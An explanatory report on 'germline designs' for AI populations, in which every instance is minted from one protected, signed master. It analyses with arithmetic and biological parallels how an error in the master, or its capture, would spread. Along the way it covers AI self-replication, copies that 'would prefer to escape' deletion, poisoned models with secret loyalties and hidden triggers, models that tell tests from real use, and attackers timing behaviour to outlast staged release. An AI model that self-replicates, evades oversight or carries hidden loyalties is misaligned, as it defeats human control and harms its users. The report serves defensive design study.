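# Corruption of the master version in germline designs for AI populations

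## What is a germline design for a population of AIs?

A germline design is a way of running many AI systems at once in which every running copy is made from one protected master version. Running copies can still learn, drift or break, but later copies do not inherit those changes. The design is meant to keep the systems from evolving. If AI systems could copy themselves, and their copies inherited their differences, the kinds that copied themselves most would become common whether or not anyone wanted them. The drawback of a germline design is that any flaw in the master version is passed to every copy made from it.

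The name comes from biology. In most animals, a small set of cells, the germline, gives rise to eggs and sperm, and the remaining cells make up the soma, or body. A mutation in a skin cell can spread through the skin and even kill the animal, but the animal's offspring do not inherit it. "Germline design" does not appear to be an established term in writing on AI. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) comes closest, using the way animals keep their germ cells separate as one model for deciding who may copy an AI and what its successors inherit. The idea is older than the name, and several groups of writers arrived at it in different ways.

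### Instances, master version and signing key

The behaviour of a modern AI model depends mostly on its weights, the numbers learned in training. Weights are a file, which a computer can copy exactly. An instance is one running copy of the system. A company may run thousands of instances of the same weights at once, each on a different task. For this reason, *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, distinguishes the partner in a single conversation from the model that all such partners share.

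The master version is the protected copy of the weights from which all instances come. In this report, minting means making a new authorised instance from the master. The minting authority decides what counts as the master and permits minting. It may be a group of people, an institution or, conceivably, another AI. From time to time the authority will want a better master, and the next one is called the successor. A lineage is all the versions and instances that descend from one master.

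The computers that run instances use a digital signature to tell an authorised copy from any other file. The authority keeps a secret number, the signing key, and uses it to compute a short string, the signature, from the file. Anyone with the matching public number can check the signature against the file, and changing one digit in the file makes the check fail.

If every machine refuses to run unsigned weights, then when an instance alters its own weights and copies them elsewhere, the altered copy won't run. An exact copy is harder to stop because its signature is still valid. To control the number of instances as well as their content, the authority has to sign a separate permit for each one, naming, for example, the machine and an expiry date. A valid signature shows only that someone with the key approved exactly this file, not that the file is any good.

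### Why copies evolve, and how the design stops them

Natural selection occurs when individuals vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit the difference. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich take these three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The conditions don't require DNA or intentions. If one AI instance in a hundred has a habit of making two copies of itself in the time that the others make one, and its copies inherit the habit, carriers will be a majority after seven rounds of copying and more than 99 per cent after fourteen.

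Cadotte gives the general form. Let *w* be the number of offspring that a type of parent is expected to leave, and *r* the share of those offspring that belong to some unwanted class. Then

share of the unwanted class in the next generation = average of *r* + Cov(*w*, *r*) / average of *w*

where the averages run over the present population and Cov, the covariance, measures how far *w* and *r* rise and fall together. In the example, *r* is 1 for carriers of the habit and 0 for everyone else. The first term is 0.01, the second is about 0.0098, and the unwanted share nearly doubles in one round. The second term is the work of selection.

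A germline design removes the covariance term. Every new instance comes from the master, so *r* is the same whatever the existing instances are like, and the covariance of anything with a constant is zero. Only the first term remains, which is the rate at which the master and the minting process themselves produce unwanted instances. That rate may be close to zero if the master is sound, but it is one if the master itself belongs to the unwanted class.

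One could also try to stop evolution by letting AI systems copy themselves and removing variation instead of inheritance. Most computer viruses reproduce, and some spread better than others, but they do not evolve because nothing introduces mutations. Even when mutations do occur, a self-copying program may not be able to evolve. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015) reports a search of 3 billion random sequences in Avida, a digital world of self-copying programs. The search found 170 that could replicate, and the paper concludes that such replicators are likely but not certain to be evolvable. Digital error correction can easily reduce the rate of ordinary copying mistakes to almost zero.

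That remedy does not address the variation that matters most in AI systems, which comes from what they learn. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reporting on work by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, points out that evolving AI could inherit acquired traits, whereas organisms must mostly wait for useful mutations. There is a case for cutting heredity because two instances with identical weights in the morning may differ by evening, and perfect copying would preserve the difference.

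A germline design has to block every route by which copies of the master version could leave heritable descendants. Cadotte lists the routes by which an AI system can leave descendants: copying, branching off a variant, deploying another instance, moving to another host, building a successor, and handing over working state. Notes that one instance leaves for the next are a channel of inheritance even if the weights don't change. Cadotte distinguishes suppression, which limits how far a lineage grows or how long it lasts, from closure, which covers every route to heritable descendants. A germline design needs closure because, if it only capped the number of copies, the survivors could still pass on whatever had helped them survive.

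Selection still happens at one point, when somebody chooses the successor. Boudry and Friederich compare this with domestication, which is usually judged by who controls reproduction. By that test, most dogs are domesticated, house cats are only partly domesticated, and an AI system that copied itself without supervision would be "going feral". In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They recommend that humans keep central, absolute control over AI reproduction.

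Researchers disagree about how much safety this provides. Boudry and Friederich expect breeders to weed out aggression and deceit, as dog breeders often have, though they warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people also breed fighting dogs. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even careful breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge a complex system only by its observed behaviour, and such tests are poor at finding rare catastrophic failures. For a germline design, this concern is the more troubling of the two, because the breeder must choose the master on incomplete evidence and that choice settles the character of the whole population.

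### Where the idea comes from

The earliest version concerned tiny self-replicating machines, which critics of nanotechnology feared might multiply out of control. Designs for self-replicating machines, from John von Neumann's onwards, had generally given each machine a full set of plans, like the one in a living cell. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) sets out an alternative called the "broadcast architecture", which K. Eric Drexler had described in *Nanosystems* (1992) and Merkle had developed further. One central computer holds the plans and broadcasts instructions, and many simple constructors carry them out step by step without storing them. Ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins, work in a similar way on messages from the nucleus.

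Freitas and Merkle claim three advantages. The replicating part becomes smaller and simpler, the operator can quickly redirect it to build something new, and the system is "inherently safe" because a constructor cut off from the broadcast can do nothing on its own. Elsewhere in the book, they require that an acceptable design be incapable of natural evolution. They acknowledge that local control is more robust and adaptable than control from a single source, but for artificial replicators they think the single source is "probably preferred" for safety reasons.

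The comparison with AI is weaker on one important point, self-copying. A constructor in the broadcast architecture cannot copy itself because it lacks the information, but the machine that runs an AI instance has the complete weights in its memory. Preventing the instance from copying itself therefore depends on access controls and signature checks, which can fail. Müller and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt, or broke into other machines and copied themselves there.

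In *Robot Evolution* (2021), Eiben, Ellers and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for physical robots that breed. The robots would reproduce only in one or a few reproduction centres, where people can count the offspring, limit the daily output, test each new robot before release and, if necessary, shut the whole process down. They worry that robots might find a way to reproduce elsewhere, and one remedy they suggest is to make every robot depend on an ingredient whose supply humans control. The signing key has roughly that role in a germline design.

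Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, asks how one might keep a very large workforce of emulations loyal. Emulations are software models that reproduce the working of particular human brains. An employer could save an emulation when it is most alert, start a copy of that saved state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold.

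The same procedure would yield workers with known motives. Testers could subject copies of the saved state to psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect the software directly, until they understood its loyalties clearly. Experience might still change a copy's values, so each copy would work only briefly before a fresh one replaced it. An unlimited number of workers could then share one tested character. Shulman's larger reason for wanting this is evolutionary. In an unregulated market, emulations that accepted risky alterations to their minds for a little more productivity would crowd out the others, and the population might end up with values that no one today would consider worth having.

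Two features of Shulman's argument also apply to germline designs. First, his copies go along with their own deletion because they care more about the group's aims than about themselves, whereas self-concerned copies "would prefer to escape". If that is right, the arrangement's safety depends partly on a disposition stored in the state from which every copy is made. Second, the method works regardless of what that state contains. Shulman notes that a government staffed from a single saved mind could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarianism.

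In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that this trade-off is worthwhile, objecting that short-lived copies of a single version could suffer from "greatly reduced innovation". Copies that adapt to different tasks become good at different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also thinks it isn't obvious that values sit in a small, separate part of a large mind that could be held fixed while the rest adapts. Most of the coordination gains Shulman describes seem to him to be available more cheaply through property rights, contracts and trade.

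Hanson concedes that workers in one range of tasks would probably all be copies of the same intensely trained emulation. He objects to what would be lost by extending this to a whole civilisation, which does little to challenge Shulman's claim that frequent replacement prevents drift. The loss still matters for safety, because an operator who discards everything that instances learn will be at a disadvantage against one who lets the best of them reproduce, and will feel some pressure to loosen the rule. Keeping a separate master for each trade would ease the pressure, but there would be more masters to protect.

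In a later paper, *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider how an institution run by AI systems could keep its goals unchanged for a very long time, including when some jobs take too long for workers to be replaced constantly. They argue that error correction can preserve a file for millions of years but can't prevent changes that come from correct processing, such as when a system learns something new and its values shift as a result. They propose giving less power to systems that have acted and learned for a long time, and more to systems close to their original state. The institution would often reset workers whose tasks need little context, and have less changed systems supervise the more experienced workers whose tasks need a great deal.

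In research, for instance, a copy that has worked on a problem for a long time would need approval for every new insight or design from copies that have spent much less time on it. These supervisors might not be able to judge the value of every step, but they would only have to stop the catastrophic ones. To counter drift that is effectively random, the paper also proposes majority votes among systems with slightly different histories.

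This partly answers Hanson, since experienced instances can keep working without later instances being copied from them. But it makes the original state the standard by which the institution judges everything else. A supervisor newly copied from the master lacks whatever the worker has picked up on the job, but it has every fault the master had from the start. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that centralising the interpretation of the institution's goals creates a single point of failure, and suggest using several sources of interpretation.

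### What can go wrong at the source

Three things at the centre need protection: the master weights, the decision to mint copies from them, and the signing key. Each can fail through error (an unintended fault) or capture (a deliberate takeover).

| | Error | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| Master weights | Training leaves a flaw that nobody notices | Someone plants hidden behaviour in the weights |
| Minting decision | The authority approves a bad version in good faith | Someone gains control of the authority and approves a version of their own |
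| Signing key | The holder loses the key or signs the wrong file | A thief uses the key to sign other weights |

Protecting any one of the master weights, the signing key and the minting decision does little to protect the other two. A thief who has the key can sign different weights even if the master is intact, and guarding the key does not stop a flawed master from being signed. The minting decision is the hardest to secure by technical means, because it is someone's judgement that a version is fit to copy.

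Error and capture also call for different defences. Spare copies in distant places protect the master against fire and disk failure. They help much less if an intruder changes the master before the authority distributes it, because every safeguard that keeps the file intact will then preserve the intruder's version. All instances come from the master, so the operators of a germline design can defend that one place instead of monitoring what perhaps millions of instances inherit.

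## How does one fault in the master reach every later instance?

Every later instance is a copy of the master, so a fault in the master reaches all of them even if the copying is accurate and no instance passes the fault to another. A germline design can make faults much rarer on average, but a fault in the master affects the whole population at once. The numbers given here for AI populations are illustrative, to keep the arithmetic simple.

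### Chains and stars

In a germline design, every AI instance comes directly from one master file, so the copies form a star. If instances reproduced themselves, they would instead form a branching chain, in which each new copy serves as an original for further copies.

Suppose each copying has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding a lasting fault. Digital copying alone is far more accurate than that, so for a chain the figure has to include whatever a working instance has picked up before it is copied. If every file in the chain is copied once per round, one file becomes slightly more than a million after twenty rounds. The average file is then ten copyings from the original, and about 1 per cent, or roughly 10,000 files, carry a fault. In a star, every file is copied directly from the original, so only about 1,000 of the same number carry one. This comparison still understates the star's advantage,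 because the master does no work and so has no chance to pick up bad habits.

The gap between the chain and the star grows with time. If someone keeps the chain's population steady by deleting half the files at random after each round, about 39 per cent of the files are faulty after 1,000 rounds, even when the faults give no advantage in copying. In the star, the share is still 1 in 1,000.

Living tissue has the same difficulty. Making *N* cells from one requires at least log₂(*N*) divisions along the longest line of descent, or about 20 for a million cells. The model in *Hierarchical tissue organization as a general mechanism* (Derényi and Szöllősi, 2017) shows that a constantly renewing tissue can stay within two divisions of that minimum if it has enough layers of cells, with slowly dividing stem cells at the root. Because the stem cells seldom divide, they keep the genetic information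 relatively safe.

How far a single fault travels also depends on the copying pattern. In a doubling chain, a fault in the first copy ends up in half the population, a fault in one of the second round's copies ends up in a quarter, and a fault in the last round affects one file. In a star, a fault either stays in the one instance where it arose or, if it is in the centre, reaches every instance minted afterwards. A chain can also start from a faulty original, but nobody goes back to that file once copying is well under way. The centre of a star remains in use, so an intruder who corrupts it in the tenth year affects every instance minted from then on.

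Viruses can copy their genomes repeatedly from one master or make copies of copies. An RNA virus makes a complementary strand of its genome inside the cell and uses that strand as a template for new genomes. In "stamping machine" replication, the template made from the infecting genome produces all the offspring in that cell. Sanjuán and Domingo-Calap (2016), in *Mechanisms of viral mutation*, explain that this limits the build-up of mutations, which would otherwise multiply as new genomes became templates. However, an error in the first copying appears in all the offspring. Many viruses do not follow this pattern strictly. Schulte, Draghi and colleagues (2015), in *Experimentally guided models reveal replication principles that shape the mutation distribution*, fitted a simulation to measurements of poliovirus in infected cells. They estimated that new viruses were about five generations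 from the infecting one, compared with one generation in pure stamping machine replication.

Copying only from a single template is slower than also copying the copies. *The evolutionary dynamics of viruses* points out that a virus using a single template produces offspring only in proportion to time, while one that copies its copies multiplies faster and gathers more mutations. If copying an AI model took one minute, a single machine copying from the master would need almost two years to make a million copies. If every copy were also copied each minute, reaching a million would take twenty minutes.

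Operators can avoid most of that delay by sending the signed file through relay servers, since the signature check catches any damage in transit. The pattern of inheritance is still a star, even though the file travels along a chain, as long as the relays cannot sign anything.

### Many small faults or one large one

If each of a million instances has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, the expected number of faulty instances is 1,000, and the actual number will nearly always lie between 900 and 1,100. The chance that all of them are faulty is one divided by a 1 followed by three million zeros, which is effectively zero.

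If all million instances instead come from one master that has a 1 in a million chance of being faulty, the expected number of faulty instances is 1, a thousand times lower than before. But the actual number of faulty instances from this cause will be either zero or a million.

The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, captures the difference. It is about 32 instances in the first population and about 1,000 in the second, even though the second has the much lower average. For *N* instances that each have a chance *p* of being faulty,

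variance of the number faulty = *N p* (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1) *ρ*]

where the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and *ρ* is the correlation between the faults of any two instances. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they all inherit the same fault or none. In a large population even a weak correlation matters. Raising *ρ* from 0 to 0.01 in the first population increases the standard deviation from 32 to about 3,200.

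Having many instances offers little protection against a faulty master, because they all inherit the fault. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the outputs of parallel instances need not be independent, and that deployments which share a model may share its weaknesses. Digital error correction has a similar limit because it relies on errors being independent. *AGI and Lock-in* considers this a fair assumption for small hardware faults, but not for an event like a meteor strike that damages every bit in a computer together. A faulty master also affects all its instances together, and it is much harder to notice than physical damage of that kind.

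Voting among instances fails for the same reason. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a scheme for approving decisions by a group of language models, rejects simple majorities because models from one family can all make the same mistake. A thousand instances of a corrupt master could all vote for the same wrong answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when one model writes, defends and tests software, flaws in its blind spots enter at the first stage and get past the other two. Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards is valid only if they fail independently, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) states in its example.

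A fault in every instance need not do harm everywhere. If the master were bad at arithmetic in one rare notation, most users would never know. The harm from even a serious weakness depends on local safeguards, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also observes. An instance that can only draft letters for a human to read will do less damage than an identical one with access to a bank's payment system.

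The chance of a faulty master also accumulates over time, because the operators will replace the master with successors. If each master has a chance *q* of being faulty, independently of the others, the chance that *T* masters in a row are all sound is (1 − *q*)^*T*. The chance of at least one faulty master is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*

With *q* = 0.001 and *T* = 1,000, this probability is 63 per cent. An operator who released a new master monthly would take 83 years to reach that figure, and one who did so daily would take less than three. Assuming independence favours the design, since a corrupt master that helped to build its successor might pass on its fault.

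How often operators should replace the master depends on how quickly a fault does its damage. If every faulty master stays in use until its scheduled replacement, the population will on average spend 0.1 per cent of its time under a faulty one, whatever the schedule. Replacing the master more often makes bad periods more likely but shorter. That would be worse if a single day under a captured master were enough for an irreversible takeover, and better if the fault needed months to do serious damage.

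### One minting site or ten

Operators could also divide the population among several minting sites, each with its own copy of the master and its own signing key. Suppose each site has a 1 per cent chance of capture. With one site, operators have a 1 per cent chance of losing the whole population. With ten independent sites that each mint a tenth of the instances, the chance of losing at least one site is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 per cent. The loss would nearly always be limited to a tenth of the population, since the chance of losing two or more sites is about 0.4 per cent.

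The expected share of captured instances is 1 per cent in both cases, so the choice between them depends on how harm grows with the share captured. The table gives the expected harm under four assumptions, as a percentage of the harm from losing everything.

| How harm depends on the share captured | One site | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the share | 1% | 1% |
| In proportion to the square of the share | 1% | 0.11% |
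| Harm only if every instance is captured | 1% | practically 0 |
| Any capture is as bad as total capture | 1% | 9.6% |

Corrupting every instance would probably do more than ten times the harm of corrupting a tenth of them. If one site in ten is corrupted, the sound instances at the other sites can still do the essential work, and people can use them to examine the suspect tenth and help replace it. If the only site is corrupted, every AI system available for the repair has the same fault, and a society that relies on those systems may have few other means of repairing them.

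Banks face a similar problem. Each bank can reduce its own risk of failure by spreading its investments, but if many banks spread them in the same way, they become more likely to fail together. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) examines this conflict in model financial systems where the damage rises disproportionately with the number of simultaneous failures. It suggests that regulators could reward banks for diversifying differently from one another. The parallel favours several masters with different origins, but a model of banks cannot show how steeply harm would rise in an AI population.

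The last row of the table is the best argument for a single site. If a captor needs only 100,000 loyal instances to seize the rest, capturing any one of ten sites could be enough. A single site is also easier to guard well, because ten sites have to share guards, money and experts. But if harm grows with the square of the share of instances captured, ten sites remain the better choice until each is more than six times as easy to capture as the single one.

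All of this assumes that the sites are independent. One attack could compromise ten sites that use the same security software. If the sites mint from identical weights, dividing the work does not protect against an error already in those weights. Protecting against both problems would require separately developed masters, which would cost more. It would also bring back a little of the competition that the germline design was meant to end, because operators would probably mint more instances from whichever master performed best.

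### How long a fault goes unnoticed

When a master becomes faulty, the damage at first is small, because all the existing instances come from a sound version. It then grows with every new instance:

reach = minting rate × time to discovery

At 10,000 new instances a day, a fault that goes unnoticed for 90 days reaches 900,000 instances. A fault that crashes every new instance and is noticed within an hour reaches about 400.

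The fault's reach includes every instance ever copied from the bad master, even those the operators have since retired. How quickly it spreads through the running population depends on how long each instance runs. If each runs for 30 days, every running instance will be faulty within 30 days of the master's corruption. If the operators replace instances daily to stop them drifting, as Shulman proposed for his emulated workers, this takes one day. Frequent replacement also speeds recovery, because the faulty instances disappear at the same pace once the operators restore a sound master.

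Software companies limit how far a fault spreads by releasing new versions gradually. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers, reports that new software or settings trigger most of the company's incidents. It recommends giving a new version to a small part of the service first and comparing the results with the rest. In its worked example, a defective version fails on 20 per cent of the requests it receives. Sending it only 5 per cent of the traffic reduces failures from 20 per cent of all requests to 1 per cent.

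The method works well for minting when faults show early. Suppose that the operators mint only 5 per cent of new instances from a successor for its first 30 days, and the rest from the old master. A fault that shows on the tenth day has then reached 5,000 instances instead of 100,000. But if the fault shows only on the ninetieth day, 60 days after the trial ended, it has reached 615,000 instances, only about a third fewer than with no trial. Google gives performance defects as an ordinary example of such a delay. They typically appear only under heavy load, so a trial at a quiet hour is likely to miss them.

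People stop making new instances from the master when they notice a fault in it, so a latent fault can reach many more instances than an obvious one. Testing before release removes the obvious faults and leaves those that seldom show, so the faults that remain are more likely to spread unnoticed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

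A growing population gives people more chances to notice a fault. Suppose each faulty instance has a 1 in a million chance per day of showing the fault, and all of them keep running. At 10,000 new instances a day, one can expect the first visible failure after about 14 days, when about 140,000 instances have the fault. If the fault is a hundred times less likely to show, both the wait and the number of instances affected are ten times as great. This estimate is optimistic because it counts the first visible failure as discovery, and an engineer may well dismiss one strange result as chance.

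An accidental error in the master shows whenever the right conditions arise, and nobody is trying to hide it. Someone who has captured the master usually does try to hide the fault, unless they only want to make the system worse. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this kind of attack sabotage and think ordinary performance tests would detect it fairly easily. They contrast it with subversion, in which the attacker makes the model serve the attacker's ends. The most advanced form of subversion is a secret loyalty, which *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes as a model covertly advancing someone's interests while appearing to operate normally.

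Banerjee and Aarne illustrate subversion with a hypothetical case set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers plant poisoned data in public code collections, and an American company trains its coding model on them. The model then adds weaknesses to software, but only when it detects signs that the software is American, and rarely enough that the total number of weaknesses looks normal for AI-written code. The attackers could also require a second signal, such as the name of a particular company, so that the behaviour doesn't appear during the developer's tests. Millions of engineers use the model for nine months before the company finds out. By then, nobody can tell which software written in those months is safe, and replacing the model doesn't fix the software it has already helped write.

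The case shows how an attacker can increase the second factor in the formula by keeping the fault hidden for longer, though it is fictional and isn't evidence of how likely such an attack is. At 10,000 instances a day, hiding for nine months instead of three raises the number of instances reached from 900,000 to about 2.7 million. Gradual release offers little protection, because an attacker who knows how long the trial lasts can delay the hidden behaviour until it ends.

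An error in the master usually causes scattered failures at first, which warn the operators while most instances are still working normally. A captor may be able to choose when every instance acts together, and then the warning comes too late. But each use of this control risks being noticed, so a captor who wants to reach the whole population has to pass up most earlier opportunities to use it.

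## How far does the comparison with germline mutation hold?

The comparison is a good guide to how a fault spreads from a single source, but not to how often faults arise or what happens to them later. In most animals, offspring do not inherit mutations in the parent's body cells, but a mutation in the egg or sperm reaches every cell of the offspring. Similarly, in a germline design, later generations do not inherit changes to a working copy, but a change to the master reaches every copy made from it. However, an animal population has many sources instead of one master, and it can get rid of bad mutations in ways that a population copied from one master cannot.

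### Germline and soma

The German biologist August Weismann distinguished germline from soma in the late nineteenth century. He argued that germ cells give rise both to the body and to the next germ cells, and that nothing passes back from the body to the germ cells. Many naturalists, including Darwin, had thought that parents could pass on traits acquired during life. Weismann cut the tails off mice for several generations, and their young still grew normal tails. The rule isn't universal. Plants make flowers from ordinary growing shoots, so a mutation in one branch can end up in the seeds.

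A somatic mutation dies with the body. A mutation in a sperm or egg cell is present in the fertilised egg, and therefore in every cell of the child, including the child's germ cells. On average, half of that child's children will inherit it.

*Similarities and differences in patterns of germline mutation between mice and humans* reports that human parents pass on about 71 new single-letter changes to each child. The rate is 1.22 × 10⁻⁸ per letter of DNA per generation, or roughly one change in 80 million letters. *Differences between germline and somatic mutation rates in humans and mice* gives almost the same rate, 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. With a generation of 30 years, 71 changes is about 2.4 a year. Body cells gain changes faster. Sequencing of healthy human tissue suggests that a stem cell in the lining of the bowel gains about 40 to 50 a year, nearly twenty times the germline figure, and that a blood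 stem cell gains fewer than 20.

The germline mutation rate per generation varies little between species. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* finds that it stays between about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per DNA letter, even though generation times differ a thousandfold. Long-lived animals must therefore accumulate germline mutations more slowly. For example, the yearly rate in mice is about 13 times the human rate.

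These rates are low considering how much damage DNA suffers. *Individual Genetic Heterogeneity* estimates that a cell may undergo more than 100,000 DNA lesions a day, including about 30,000 where the DNA has lost a base. Repair enzymes fix nearly all of these lesions before the cell copies its DNA and makes the errors permanent.

Germ cells have further protection. A woman's egg cells finish dividing before she is born, so they go through few rounds of copying. The stem cells that make sperm keep dividing throughout adult life, which is one reason fathers pass on more new mutations than mothers. Germ cells also produce short RNA molecules that shut down mobile DNA, stretches of the genome that can move into a gene and break it. A germ cell with damage it can't repair often destroys itself.

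A germline design can easily imitate some of this. The master does no work, every instance is copied directly from it, and any machine can discard a copy that fails the signature check. None of these measures helps with a fault that was in the master before anyone signed it.

### A bull and a sperm donor

Natural mating limits how many young one animal can have. Artificial insemination raises that limit enormously, and two cases show what happens when a widely used source has a hidden fault.

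Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief was a Holstein bull born in 1962. Breeders prized his line for its milk, and *A Review of Selected Genes with Known Effects on Performance and Health* credits him with more than 16,000 daughters, 500,000 granddaughters and 2 million great-granddaughters. He also carried one faulty copy of *APAF1*, a gene that embryos need to develop. A single changed DNA letter cuts off more than half of the resulting protein. A calf with one faulty copy is healthy, but a calf with two dies between 60 and 200 days into the pregnancy. *Selected Monogenic Genetic Diseases in Holstein Cattle* reports that the mutation caused an estimated 525,000 spontaneous abortions worldwide over 35 years, at a cost of 420 million US dollars. *Allele Frequency of APAF1 Mutation in Holstein Cattle in Brazil* puts the loss at 450 million dollars.

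For decades nobody connected these losses, probably because they were too rare for farmers to notice among the pregnancies cows lose for many other reasons. If 5 per cent of cattle carry the mutation and mate at random, both parents are carriers in 1 mating out of 400. A quarter of the embryos from those matings inherit two faulty copies, so the mutation ends 1 pregnancy in 1,600.

Geneticists found the fault by reading marker letters across the genomes of many cattle and searching for common stretches of DNA that hardly any living animal carried in two copies. Sonstegard, Cole and colleagues (2013), in *Identification of a Nonsense Mutation in CWC15 Associated with Decreased Reproductive Efficiency*, used this method on 5,288 Jersey cattle and found a different mutation that kills embryos. In a sample of that size, if a stretch of DNA made up 10 per cent of the copies at its place in the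 genome, about 53 animals should have two copies. If none do, something in that stretch is probably lethal. In Holsteins, the search turned up a suspicious stretch on chromosome 5. Researchers traced it to Chief and then identified the broken gene, almost half a century after his birth.

Replacing Chief with younger bulls did not solve the problem, because some of the most popular were his descendants and carried the same mutation. The operators of a germline design could make the same mistake by replacing a faulty master with a successor built from it, which could carry the same fault.

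In the second case, a healthy Danish student began donating to the European Sperm Bank in 2005 after passing all its medical tests (EBU, *Donor 7069*, 2025). Some of his sperm carried a mutation in *TP53*, a gene that helps prevent cancer. Children who inherit the mutation have up to a 90 per cent chance of developing cancer during their lives. The bank sold his sperm to 67 clinics in 14 countries. In December 2025, a group of European broadcasters counted at least 197 children conceived with his sperm. Requena (2026) raised the count to 210 in *La historia de Julie, sobreviviente de cáncer tras heredar la mutación genética*.

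Routine screening of donors does not include *TP53*, and a blood test would have missed the mutation because it was absent from the rest of his body. B.T.'s *Styrelse ser risiko for fejl i sager om sygdomme hos sæddonorer* (2026) cites a review by the Danish Patient Safety Authority that found the mutation in only 11 to 19 per cent of his sperm cells. *A case of germline mosaicism for a 7q32.1q33 deletion* (Chalas, Receveur and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar, earlier case, in which a sperm donor was missing a piece of a chromosome in only part of his germline.

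The bank had a warning three years before it stopped selling the sperm. DW's *Sperm bank sold man's cancer-linked genes across Europe* (2025) reports that the bank learned in 2020 that a child of this donor had the mutation, and quarantined his sperm. A test came back negative, and the bank resumed sales. In European Sperm Bank's *Response from ESB to the submission from DR and associated news outlets* (2025), the company maintains that it followed Danish rules, which put the risk that a donor without symptoms or a detectable mutation will pass the same condition to another child at less than 1 per cent. For this donor the risk was 11 to 19 per cent. The bank ordered a more specialised test only when it heard of a second affected child in 2023, and then blocked the donor permanently.

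Doctors needed even longer to see the whole pattern. At a meeting of hereditary cancer specialists in 2024, several realised that patients they had thought were isolated cases had the same father. In May 2025, Jack Guy reported for CNN on a conference talk by the biologist Edwige Kasper, who had traced 67 of the children to 46 families. Farrant (2025), in *Sperm donor with undetected cancer gene linked to nearly 200 children*, adds that 23 of the 67 had the variant and ten already had cancer. Those 23 are 34 per cent of the group, well above the share the sperm figures predict, perhaps because doctors heard first from families with a sick child.

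Reaching the families was slow. One Belgian clinic took a year and a half to warn a mother because it had lost her contact details when it changed computer systems, and other families learned of the mutation from the news or from other parents. The Danish review notes that clinics must keep tracing records for 30 years, during which software becomes obsolete, clinics close and families move. Supervision was also weak. In B.T.'s *Styrelse erkender mangelfuld kontrol med sædbanker* (2026), the Patient Safety Authority admits that it had not made the on-site inspections the law requires after serious incidents of this kind.

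The cancer geneticist Clare Turnbull, quoted by Farrant, called the case a coincidence of two exceptionally unusual events, a very rare mutation and a very heavily used donor. The mutation was certainly rare, but overuse of donors seems to have been less unusual. The Brussels Times' *Genetic issues and broken legal limits* (2026) reports 121 known breaches of Belgium's limit of six women per donor. It also describes a second Danish donor, from another sperm bank, who had a suspected disease-causing variant and 53 children in Belgium alone. Most breaches must involve far fewer children than 210. Still, when heavy use is common, a rare fault will eventually occur in a heavily used source.

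The donor's case suggests that checking the source is not enough for a germline design. The fault was absent from his blood but present in some of his sperm. Similarly, if the minting process altered some of the copies, operators who inspected only the master would find nothing wrong. They therefore need to check the copies too, which is much easier with files than with sperm.

### Mutations that promote their own transmission

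The fault in Chief did not promote its own spread. Some mutations do, and they are the closest biological parallel to capture. Biologists call them selfish, though no intention is involved. They become common, even if they harm the animal, because they affect which germ cells multiply or which genes get into the next generation.

A mutation in the testis can make a sperm-producing stem cell divide a little faster or survive a little better. The cell's descendants then gradually displace their neighbours, and an increasing share of the man's sperm carries the mutation. Several childhood disorders arise this way, including Apert syndrome, which affects the skull and hands. The mutation leaves the father healthy and harms only the child.

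Turnbull thinks that this is what happened in the Danish donor. TheHealthSite's *Sperm Donor With Cancer-Causing Gene Fathered Almost 200 Children Across Europe*, reporting on the same investigation, instead dates the mutation to before his birth. The published percentages fit either account, but the second would allow a simpler explanation. A stem cell with one mutated copy of a gene passes it to half of its sperm, so if 11 to 19 per cent of the sperm carried the mutation, about 22 to 38 per cent of the stem cells must have had it. A mutation that arose in the embryo, when the future germline was still a handful of cells, could have reached that share by luck, while one that arose in an adult would have had to spread among a vast number of cells.

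The other form is meiotic drive. Normally, each of a parent's two copies of a gene has an equal chance of getting into a sperm or egg. A driving gene gets into more than half, in some cases by disabling the sperm that lack it. A well-known example is the *t* haplotype in mice, which males with one copy pass to most of their young.

Drive can make a harmful gene common. Let *k* be the share of a carrier's offspring that inherit the gene, and *s* the proportion by which the gene reduces the number of offspring. In a stable population, an average animal leaves two offspring. While the gene is rare, nearly all carriers have one copy and mate with non-carriers, so each leaves

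2*k*(1 − *s*)

offspring that carry it, and the gene spreads if this is more than 1. An ordinary gene has *k* = 0.5 and can't spread if it does any harm. If *k* is 0.9 in both sexes, the gene spreads even when it costs its carriers up to 44 per cent of their offspring.

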